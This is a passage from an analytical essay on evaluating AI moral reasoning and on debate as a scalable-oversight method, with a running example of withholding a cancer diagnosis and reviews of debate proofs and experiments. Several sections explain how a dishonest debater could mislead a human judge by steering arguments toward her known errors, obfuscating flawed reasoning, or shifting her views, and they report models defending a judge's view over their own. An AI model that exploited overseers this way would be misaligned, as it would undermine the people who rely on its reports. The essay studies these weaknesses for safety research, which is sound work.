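The defenses that failed did so mostly because the judges thought the model had not given enough support for its conclusion. Few failed for making unbelievable claims, and almost none for being irrelevant. Henselmans and colleagues found that the weak defenses were not longer than the strong ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in the poorly supported defenses and about 9 times in the rest. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cells. Much more often, they kept the verdict and made it more conditional.

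Suppose the coordinator first says that silence was right. When the reviewer asks whether the father might want to decide about chemotherapy himself, the coordinator says that silence may have been right as long as no decision was pending. The judges would probably mark it down, because its answers now support less than it originally claimed. But a wise adviser who had just learned about the clinic's message might give the same answer, and so might an evasive one who retreats under any pressure. The scoring rules account for the narrowing of the claim but not for whether the concession was justified, so they can't distinguish the two advisers.

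Henselmans and colleagues suggest tests in which the people affected by a decision take part in the exchange and can accept or reject a concession. Until someone runs such tests, Claude's high failure rate could mean that it is evasive, unusually willing to reconsider, or some of both. Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro both averaged 0.79 out of 1, but DeepSeek failed only 4.3% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the nine models tested in the study, one of the two judges, and the only judge that classified the arguments and worded the questions. The researchers therefore checked how GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, had scored Claude's defenses. Claude did worst on whether the defense as a whole gave enough support, and GPT-5.4 failed its defenses on this criterion at essentially the same rate as Claude did.

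This makes it unlikely that Claude's result comes from judging itself unusually harshly. But the two judges could fail the same number of defenses while disagreeing about which ones fail, and both applied rules that penalize narrowing a claim. Nobody else classified the arguments or wrote the questions, so the check does not cover those steps. GPT-5.4 was also both a judge and a subject, and it had the lowest failure rate of the nine. The check is more reassuring in its case, since Claude disagreed with GPT-5.4's assessment of its own defenses only 0.5% of the time.

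A pass on this test is weak evidence of wisdom when nearly everything passes. GPT-5.4's defenses passed 99% of the time, so if the chance that one of its verdicts was wise started at 50%, a pass could raise it to about 50.5% at most. The test is more useful when a defense fails, because a defense that contradicts itself or rests on a false premise is faulty whatever the right answer to the dilemma is.

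### Good answers that don't come from moral reasoning

A model's verdict may survive every objection and still not come from the reasons the model gives for it. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, an evaluator struggles to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. "You can perform well but not understand", co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026).

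A model that has only learned the usual answers may fail in an unusual case, so Haas and colleagues want to test models on questions the models have not seen before, in versions that differ by one detail. Some details should change the answer (hiding something from one's spouse is more acceptable if it is a surprise party), while others, such as the day of the week, should make no difference. The researchers also describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

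Henselmans and colleagues think their results count against the strongest version of the worry, that a model which merely imitates moral reasoning will collapse when someone challenges the steps of its argument. The models did not collapse, but an imitator might not have either. Models learn from large amounts of human argument, including many replies to standard objections, so they could have learned to imitate the replies along with the arguments.

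Two other findings suggest that a good defense of a verdict reveals less about the model's judgment than one would hope. The researchers could read the reasoning of some models, and each of these reached its verdict with one type of argument but justified it with another on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. (Claude classified all the arguments, so some of the mismatch may be noise.) Henselmans and colleagues also report that the same models gave inconsistent verdicts in their companion study, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). A model can apparently defend a verdict well even if it would not reliably give the same verdict again.

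If we use another AI to check whether a model has real moral sensitivity, we then have to ask whether the second AI has it. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, call this an "acute bootstrapping problem" and compare it to students marking each other's homework. In their alternative, which needs no judge, they asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories and asked again. Software that compares the meaning of texts gave the two lists an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. So the models mostly kept noticing the same things, but Kilov and colleagues admit that a model that gave the same vague list every time would get a perfect score.

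Two judgments can take account of the same features but weigh them differently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier study in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but both results would make sense if distractions affect how models weigh considerations more than which ones they notice.

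The facsimile problem applies to critics too, but it often doesn't matter. Once the reviewer has read the clinic's message about chemotherapy, it makes no difference to her how the critic came to mention it, and a search engine could have served just as well. How the critic arrived at an objection matters when she can't confirm the objection herself and has to take the critic's word, as she does when the objection is about how much weight a consideration should get.

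### Which objections the critic chooses to make

AI critics look well suited to finding overlooked interests. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared their lists with ones written by philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models listed between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points, according to an AI judge. In a second comparison, eleven models listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had listed.

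Most of that surplus was about how to conduct the analysis, such as framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. The models made 3,388 such points that the philosophers did not, compared with 827 the other way around. The two sides were close on consequences, duties, rights and roles, with 1,448 points made only by models and 1,330 only by philosophers. This still favors using a critic, because each side made points that the other missed. Zhu and Lazar do not claim to have shown that a model's final recommendation is reasonable, which their method could not test.

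A useful critic has to choose which of the many possible points to raise, and its choice depends on what it treats as important. Suppose a critic tells the reviewer about the treatment deadline, the son and an unsigned will. She can confirm all three objections, and together they push her toward telling the father. Another critic might mention that he stopped eating for a week after his first diagnosis, that he once walked out of a talk about survival rates, and that his own mother died without being told. She can confirm these too, and they push her the other way. Each critic has influenced how she will weigh the case without saying how much any point should count.

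Some evidence suggests that models draw on a narrow range of values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgments. The models matched people well when people mostly agreed, but relied on fewer values than people did when people were divided. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so the problem may be partly fixable. Still, an AI critic is likely to have the narrowest view in the contested cases where the reviewer most needs help.

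The reviewer can ask the same critic to attack the opposite verdict, as debate routinely does by giving each side its own advocate. If the critic finds equally serious flaws in a decision to tell the father, the length of its first list of flaws means little. She can also set the critic's questions in advance. *Developing an ethics support tool for dealing with dilemmas around client autonomy* describes a booklet for care dilemmas that takes the user through six questions. A fixed list prevents the critic from choosing questions to suit a conclusion, but whoever wrote the list had to decide what was worth asking. This booklet also includes norms and values drawn from earlier case discussions.

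Suppose the reviewer does all this and accepts only the objections she can confirm. She will reject the coordinator's original defense, since it rested on a false claim about treatment. Two plans may survive criticism. The doctor could tell the father this week, or could first ask him whether he would like to discuss his results or have his daughter handle them. The critic has made her review less circular, because she now has fewer and better options and has relied on its moral judgment only for the choice of what to mention. If she then asks the critic which plan is wiser and follows its answer, she is trusting it in the same way she was unwilling to trust the coordinator.

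## What debate guarantees, and what it takes from the judge

When a single AI critic recommends one plan over another, the reviewer has to notice by herself if it exaggerates a flaw or leaves out an awkward fact. Debate adds a second AI system that is rewarded for pointing out such errors and omissions. Researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate lets a weak judge reach correct verdicts on questions far too hard for her to answer alone. One of those assumptions concerns the judge's own answers and is much harder to accept in ethics than in arithmetic.

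### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with these steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same, so neither system has to defend something false.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
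5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, even though nobody has mentioned beaches or the price of flights. Bob would also have won if Alice had proposed Hawaii instead, because changing the subject concedes the point.

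The judge can learn a lot from such a short exchange if both systems are good at the game. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, Alice would have used it, so the one line of argument the judge sees is evidence about all the lines she doesn't see. Irving and colleagues compare her to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

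Debate works only if, as *AI safety via debate* puts it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### The result from complexity theory

Counting prime numbers shows how much a weak judge can do. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. The judge has no time to count them, so she asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, perhaps whether 999,981 is prime. The judge can see that it isn't, because its digits add up to 45, so it is divisible by 3. She has caught the lie by doing some addition and testing one number.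 For numbers of up to a hundred digits, which no computer could check one by one, the debate would take only about 330 rounds.

The general result is about a judge H that can carry out only quick computations, meaning ones whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one AI system supplies a solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, much as a person can check a completed sudoku that she couldn't have solved. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob may reply with any statement y, Alice can win exactly when

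there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question and 1 means that H sides with Alice. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in many board games.

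Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and it is highly idealized. Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. The judge in the proof is an algorithm, H, and for each problem the mathematician can choose an H that gets the last question right, which nobody can do when choosing a reviewer. Irving and colleagues note that one can easily believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still be skeptical about it on complex moral questions. They ask whether argument will move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

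### The father's case, argued down to one question

Suppose the reviewer sets up a debate between the two plans that survived the critic's objections. Alice argues that the doctor should tell the father this week. Bob argues that the doctor should first ask the father whether he wants to discuss his results or have his daughter handle them. Alice objects that the father can't sensibly hand over a decision about chemotherapy if he doesn't know there is one. Bob answers that the father has had cancer before and knows what such a question from a doctor may mean. Alice says the father still won't know he has only three weeks. Bob accepts this but argues that the news would hurt the father badly, since he stopped eating for a week after his first diagnosis and is frailer now. The reviewer can confirm both facts. Alice doesn't dispute them but replies that the father's claim to know is stronger.

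Alice and Bob now disagree only about whether sparing this man the distress outweighs his claim to know. The reviewer has to answer that question, and the debate ends.

The debate has saved the judge a lot of work, because she did not have to think of the considerations herself and can ignore everything the two systems agree about. But the debate about primes ended with a far easier question than the one it started with. The last question about the father is shorter than the original, but it is still the hard part, with the factual issues removed, so a reviewer who doubted her judgment at the start has the same reason to doubt it now.

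Alice could go further and describe a husband who hides his wife's diagnosis so that she won't cancel their anniversary trip. If the reviewer is sure that he acts wrongly, Bob has to name a difference between the two cases, and the reviewer then has to decide whether it matters. This could help a good deal, because a judge would need less practical wisdom if the debate ended on a question nearly everybody answers well. But nobody has shown that debates about contested cases can usually end on such a question, and deciding whether a difference matters may be no easier than answering the original question.

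Debate also has difficulty with weighing, because a debate follows one line of argument and many judgments combine several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could state a summary and the other could challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine in a way as simple as addition, as counts of primes do, but they are unsure about other cases. Moral considerations often can't simply be added. The father's frailty makes the news harder to bear, but it also makes his remaining time more precious, so a reviewer who looks at only one of these effects will misjudge how much his frailty counts.

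### The long computation behind a short debate

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separate what the debate does from what the judge does. They treat a debate as a shortcut to the result of a computation, M, that would take far too many resources to run. M typically works through a tree of arguments and consults a human judge, H, at the end points. M(H) is the result of running M with that judge's answers.

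If every statement allows ten replies, a debate of six statements has a million possible endings. M would ask the judge a million questions and work backward from her answers to find which side has a winning line of argument. With perfect players, a debate reaches the same result after she answers one question.

Relying on a debate therefore means accepting both that the debate gives the same result as M(H) and that M(H) is safe, which for the reviewer means that she ought to act on the verdict. The theorem about PSPACE supports only the first claim. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that M must do a lot for the second to hold. If the judge's errors are random, M can query her repeatedly and use her most common answer. If she makes the same mistake every time, M has to reach the right verdict through other questions that her mistake doesn't affect.

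Suppose the reviewer always gives too much weight to sparing people distress. If she ran M in full, she would answer a million questions and still give distress too much weight. A perfect debate would reach the same wrong verdict in a few minutes, because it reduces her work but takes her answers as given.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. They suggest comparing people's judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics. In other fields, they suggest checking at least that the judgments look reasonable and free of known biases, though people may have biases that nobody has noticed. Their sketch is about an AI system that does AI research, and it excludes questions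 that involve value judgments. This restriction is sensible, but it means one of the most detailed arguments for debate does not cover the father's case.

Buhl and colleagues also describe how M can go wrong even when each answer is reasonable. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end points would miss the switch. For example, "harm" could mean distress when Bob argues that the news would harm the father, and loss of control over his life when Alice argues that silence would harm him.

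Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. In their own model, which has one AI system and no opponent, the person can make mistakes. They prove a limit on how often she will accept a false claim, but the proof takes as given how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often she carries out a check incorrectly. The first rate is easy to work out for some tasks. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and violates one, checking one requirement at random will miss the problem 49 times in 50. Nobody has a comparable figure for whether distress outweighs a claim to know. The model also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and some philosophers deny that moral verdicts are.

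### A judge who is usually right

A judge who is right about most moral questions may not be right about most debates. Suppose the reviewer would answer 95% of 10,000 ordinary moral questions correctly. Most of the 500 she gets wrong are about deceptions that seem kind.

Alice and Bob choose which questions arise, so a system that needs a wrong verdict can look for a line of argument that ends on one of the 500 questions the judge gets wrong. If debates ended on ordinary questions picked at random, about one in twenty would end on such a question. But suppose the system has 20 lines to choose from, each with an independent 5% chance of ending on one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 90 lines it is 99%. In the worst case, she is wrong about every question that decides a debate, although she is still right about 95% of ordinary questions.

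Training rewards winning, so if certain arguments win because of the judge's mistakes, they will become more common, even if neither system sets out to deceive her.

An honest opponent can steer too. Bob might move the debate toward questions that the judge answers well, or tell her that she tends to excuse kind deceptions and give her an example she recognizes. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It makes the judge better than she would be alone if she is good enough to correct a bias when someone reveals it. But if she is happy to hear her bias confirmed, the winning strategy is to confirm it, and debate makes her worse. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates these outcomes, but they call this only an intuition and add that the threshold could differ for each question.

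A reviewer who doubts her practical wisdom doesn't know whether she is above or below the threshold. Finding out would require debates with known answers, and Irving and Askell acknowledge that debate is meant for problems whose answers aren't known. They propose starting with subjects where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't. This is a reasonable start, but skill at judging arguments about physics may not carry over to arguments about how much a daughter's wishes should count.

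### Letting one side overrule the judge

Hilton and Irving propose a partial repair. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may change the judge's answers, but only on a share ε of questions. To win, Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes.

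If ε is 5%, Bob can overrule the reviewer on 500 of the 10,000 questions. These could be the 500 that the reviewer gets wrong, so if Bob can find them, Alice can't win by exploiting the reviewer's mistakes. A list of the questions to overrule would be too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up. The protocol would also test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

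"5% of questions" could mean 5% of the questions people normally face or 5% of the questions that trained debaters raise, and the difference matters a great deal. Hilton and Irving warn that the two sets of questions may be very different, and that strange questions from debaters could all fall within the small share that people get wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters raise, but they would still have to assume an error rate on them.

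In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could confirm a value for ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that teams of experts with plenty of time can sometimes provide better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. He also said that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would make the system about as cautious as it can be while still making progress, but that limit has nothing to do with how often the judge is wrong. Comparing the judge's answers with those of experts is better where more time and expertise bring people closer to the truth. McGrath's point about philosophers' failure to converge is a reason to doubt that time and expertise do this in ethics.

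Wei Dai also worried that Bob could use the rule to defeat a correct argument. Questions about giving patients bad news surely make up far less than 5% of ordinary moral questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that bears on the father. Alice would then lose even if the doctor really should tell him this week, and would also lose when defending the opposite plan. The rule protects the reviewer from being misled, but in this case it could do so by preventing Alice from establishing either answer.

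Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second AI system because they think it may be unrealistic to assume that two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. In their main setting, a single system proves its result to a verifier, who spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind it. This works if changing a small share of those judgments would not change the result. They suggest making results robust in this way by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps when a mistake depends on the wording, and a majority answer helps when people make different mistakes. Neither corrects a mistake that most people make however the question is worded, such as giving too much weight to a parent's peaceful summer.

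### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem's perfect debaters can always find the flaw in a bad argument, but real ones may not. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how a dishonest system can exploit this by breaking an easy question into many hard subclaims. The honest system may detect that the conclusion is false, which means at least one subclaim is false, but be unable to identify which. Under the original rules it has to pick one to challenge, and it will usually pick the wrong one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously when researchers tried recursive debates.

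An ethical argument could work the same way. Alice might go from "he has not asked" to "he would want his daughter to choose his treatment" in forty small steps, each fairly plausible. Bob and the reviewer might both be sure that something has gone wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives a protocol in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

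Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither system can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Faced with the forty steps, Bob can call each of them slightly doubtful, and Alice has to show which of these doubts is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computing. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.)

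An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent subclaims to all be true. If each has a probability of 99%, the chance that they all hold is 82%, but at 95% each it falls to 36%. Few people can tell 99% from 95% on a moral question, so people have good reason to distrust an argument that depends on the difference. The protocol rejects such arguments, including some that are correct.

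Contested ethical cases may often produce unstable arguments, because the considerations on each side are nearly balanced. If a slight change in the severity of the father's distress would reverse the verdict, Alice will probably lose whichever plan she defends. The reviewer should conclude only that Alice's argument was too delicate to rely on, not that the other plan is right.

Prover-estimator debate makes progress toward getting real AI systems to reproduce M(H). But it models human judgment as an oracle, a source the protocol can consult and whose answers it treats as correct, so it doesn't improve those answers.

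Debate might even make them worse while reaching correct verdicts. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a system can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their mathematical model, each round's choice conveys a little information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not study changes in people's moral views. But a reviewer who has judged fifty debates where the winning side stressed how fragile old people are may well judge the next one differently. Every proof about M(H) treats H as fixed, but the debaters might be changing it.

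### What makes the judge's answer right

How much this matters depends on what it means for the judge to be right. Irving and Askell distinguish between actions that people consider good and actions that are good in some objective sense, even if most people disagree. They aim at the first, because the second is "not yet available as a target for AI training". By what people consider good, they mean the answer a person would give if someone pointed out her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as she wanted. They identify this standard with reflective equilibrium.

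On this view, debate comes close to escaping the recognition circle. When the reviewer decides whether distress outweighs a claim to know, she is consulting her own values, and she has an authority about those that she lacks about prime numbers. If she gets the answer wrong, she has missed something she would accept on reflection, and the opposing system gains by showing it to her. She does not need to recognize wisdom greater than any she could reach. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described a similar standard, by which a good answer is what a person would say if she thought more and had more resources. M resembles that person fairly well, since it goes through every argument and queries the judge about each. Being right would therefore consist in something close to M(H), and a debate that reproduced M(H) would do nearly all that anyone could ask.

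Even then, the reviewer would be answering right after listening to two skilled persuaders, and she might answer differently after a year's thought. Her conclusion after that year might also depend on which arguments she heard first, in which case there would be no single answer for the debate to find. Irving and Askell themselves say that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. We would also have to decide whose reflection counts. If the right answer is the one the father would endorse, the reviewer has no special authority and is only guessing what he would endorse.

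Lackey's white supremacist is a harder case for this view, because debate would work as well for him as for anyone else. A defender of the view can reply that racist views usually depend on false beliefs about people, which an opposing debater would expose. That is probably true of most such views, but if one survived the debate, the defender would have to say that it was right for the person who held it.

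Many people find this impossible to accept, which is the best reason for thinking that "right" means something more. A slaveholder who had heard every argument and still kept his slaves would have been wrong, and it would be odd to say that he was wrong only because he hadn't reflected for long enough. When the reviewer worries that she lacks practical wisdom, she seems to mean more than that she might change her mind later. If so, debate can establish what follows from her answers, but nothing in these protocols connects her answers to what is actually right.

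On this view, debate still reduces the circularity. Like a critic, a good opponent can expose false beliefs, contradictions and overlooked interests without anyone having to trust its values. The reviewer still does the remaining weighing, but it is now one short question that other people can read and answer for themselves. However, the two AI systems choose the question, and she has no better evidence than before that she answers such questions well.

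Sometimes the best answer is that the question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system for admitting ignorance only if it can defend that answer against its opponent, since debate would be useless if the answer always won. Irving and Askell add that when people still disagree, an AI system can choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while they deliberate further. Waiting is usually safe, but in the father's case it prolongs the silence, which is one of the things in dispute. He also has three weeks to decide about chemotherapy.

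## Experiments on debate about disputed facts and moral questions

The proofs about debate take the judge's answers as given. Real judges usually have opinions before a debate starts, and some of those opinions are wrong. Researchers have tested whether debate corrects these wrong opinions, mostly on factual questions with known answers. A few have also run debates on moral questions, where nobody can score the judges against known answers.

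### Strong opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because people had strong views about it but good evidence existed. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with skeptical ones.

A judge first said whether she thought a claim was true. She then had three rounds of argument with AI systems, which could cite reference sources and took her questions. Afterward, she judged the claim again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about half the time.

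| Judges' views of COVID-19 | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's most prominent figure, a 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream views, compares their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after hearing the adviser. Debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points, both for them and for skeptical judges. The gap is so large because the adviser often talked people with mainstream views out of correct answers. Among skeptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

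The adviser sessions also show that a person's agreement can be weak evidence that an adviser is right. The published figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If an adviser is as likely to be right as wrong, a judge's agreement raises the chance that it is right from 50% to only about 57%.

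In the debates, judges sided with the correct debater 70% of the time, 2.3 times as often as with the wrong one. Some of this accuracy came from what they already knew, since their answers before the debate were right 1.7 times as often as they were wrong.

### Unfamiliar facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that, unlike COVID-19, most people know little about. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable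 supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the false statement.

The study had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. Each participant either saw one debate or questioned one adviser.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and four switched from right to wrong. Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Among the 80 people who heard a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points after a debate.

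This is good evidence that debate can undo a misconception, but weaker evidence that it makes people reliable, because 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. When Carro and colleagues followed the debate with a different question on the same topic, people got 58.4% right, which chance could also explain. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside expert checked them.

Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. For two Gemini models and GPT-4o, any change was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models had probably been trained on most of these facts, so the debates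 could add little and could still mislead them.

The earlier COVID-19 study was more encouraging about AI judges. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged the debates about as accurately as people did, and reached 78.5% accuracy when its instructions gave it a participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. The results seem to depend a lot on the model and the questions, so a developer could not assume that debate would help an untested AI judge.

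### Several judges instead of one

Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy more than letting them discuss the question. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 afterwards (62.5%). Giving more weight to the more confident members raised the final number by only two, to 47 (65.3%), the best result for human judges in the study. Some participants also discussed the question in an online chat after the debate, but their accuracy hardly changed (63% before the chat and 62% after).

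Weighting votes by confidence makes sense if confident people are more often right. On these factual questions, judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. We have less reason to expect this in ethics. If Aristotle was right that people with a false view of what is best tend not to notice their error, the most confident member of a moral panel could easily be its worst judge.

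The AI panels behaved differently. Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge to start from either the true or the false general belief, and set up panels of three or seven in which one belief had one more judge than the other. The judges read a debate, gave their verdicts, discussed them and answered again. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew on five models.

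| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Conformity explains part of what happened in the uniform panels. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. But conformity alone would affect correct and mistaken minorities equally, and the correct ones changed their answers more often, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false views may have been more persuasive, or that judges whose instructions had given them a false belief held on to it more firmly.

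Differences between the models probably help to explain the reversal in mixed panels. After debates, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that started with the false belief became a little less accurate (from 13% to 8%), whereas copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same position became more accurate (from 4% to 20%). A mixed panel may therefore include mistaken judges who can change their minds, while the judges on an all-Claude panel all resist correction in the same way. The judges on mixed panels also imitated people of different ages and backgrounds, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of models mattered. The reversal is statistically clear only for panels of seven.

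Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. In uniform panels of three, requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. But mixing models does not always help much. *SLMJury*, a 2026 study of small AI judges, tried every panel of three from its five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *SLMJury* attributes the tiny gain to the judges making mostly the same mistakes.

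### Debates in which the debaters have opinions

Irving and colleagues based debate on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments treat whichever debater argues for the false answer as the liar, but a debater who sincerely believes a false answer isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore asked whether models argue better for what they believe. This let them use questions with no agreed answer.

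The researchers put 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, to each of four models five times. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief, then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Every pair of models debated every remaining question, with each model arguing both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

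All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. If the judge shares most of the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training may, then a debater arguing for its own opinion is usually also arguing for the judge's, and would win more often even if its arguments were no better.

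A second comparison makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, and rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The models were apparently winning with their worse arguments. (GPT-5-chat's own opinions may have influenced its ratings, of course.)

When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. This is a problem for Irving and colleagues' original rules, which let both systems give the same answer. If both expect the reviewer to favor the coordinator's silence, both may defend it, and the reviewer will hear no case against it.

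Even if models really are more persuasive when sincere, they can be sincerely wrong, like Plato's false doctor.

### How the order of speaking changes moral verdicts

A fair procedure should give the same verdict whichever side speaks first. But in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the judge favored the second debater in five of the six pairings of models when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying.

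Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, examined the form of the exchange in much more detail. They took the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided readers from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Models discussed who was to blame until they agreed or reached four rounds, with no separate judge. The researchers ran more than 30,000 debates, including a second set with open-source models.

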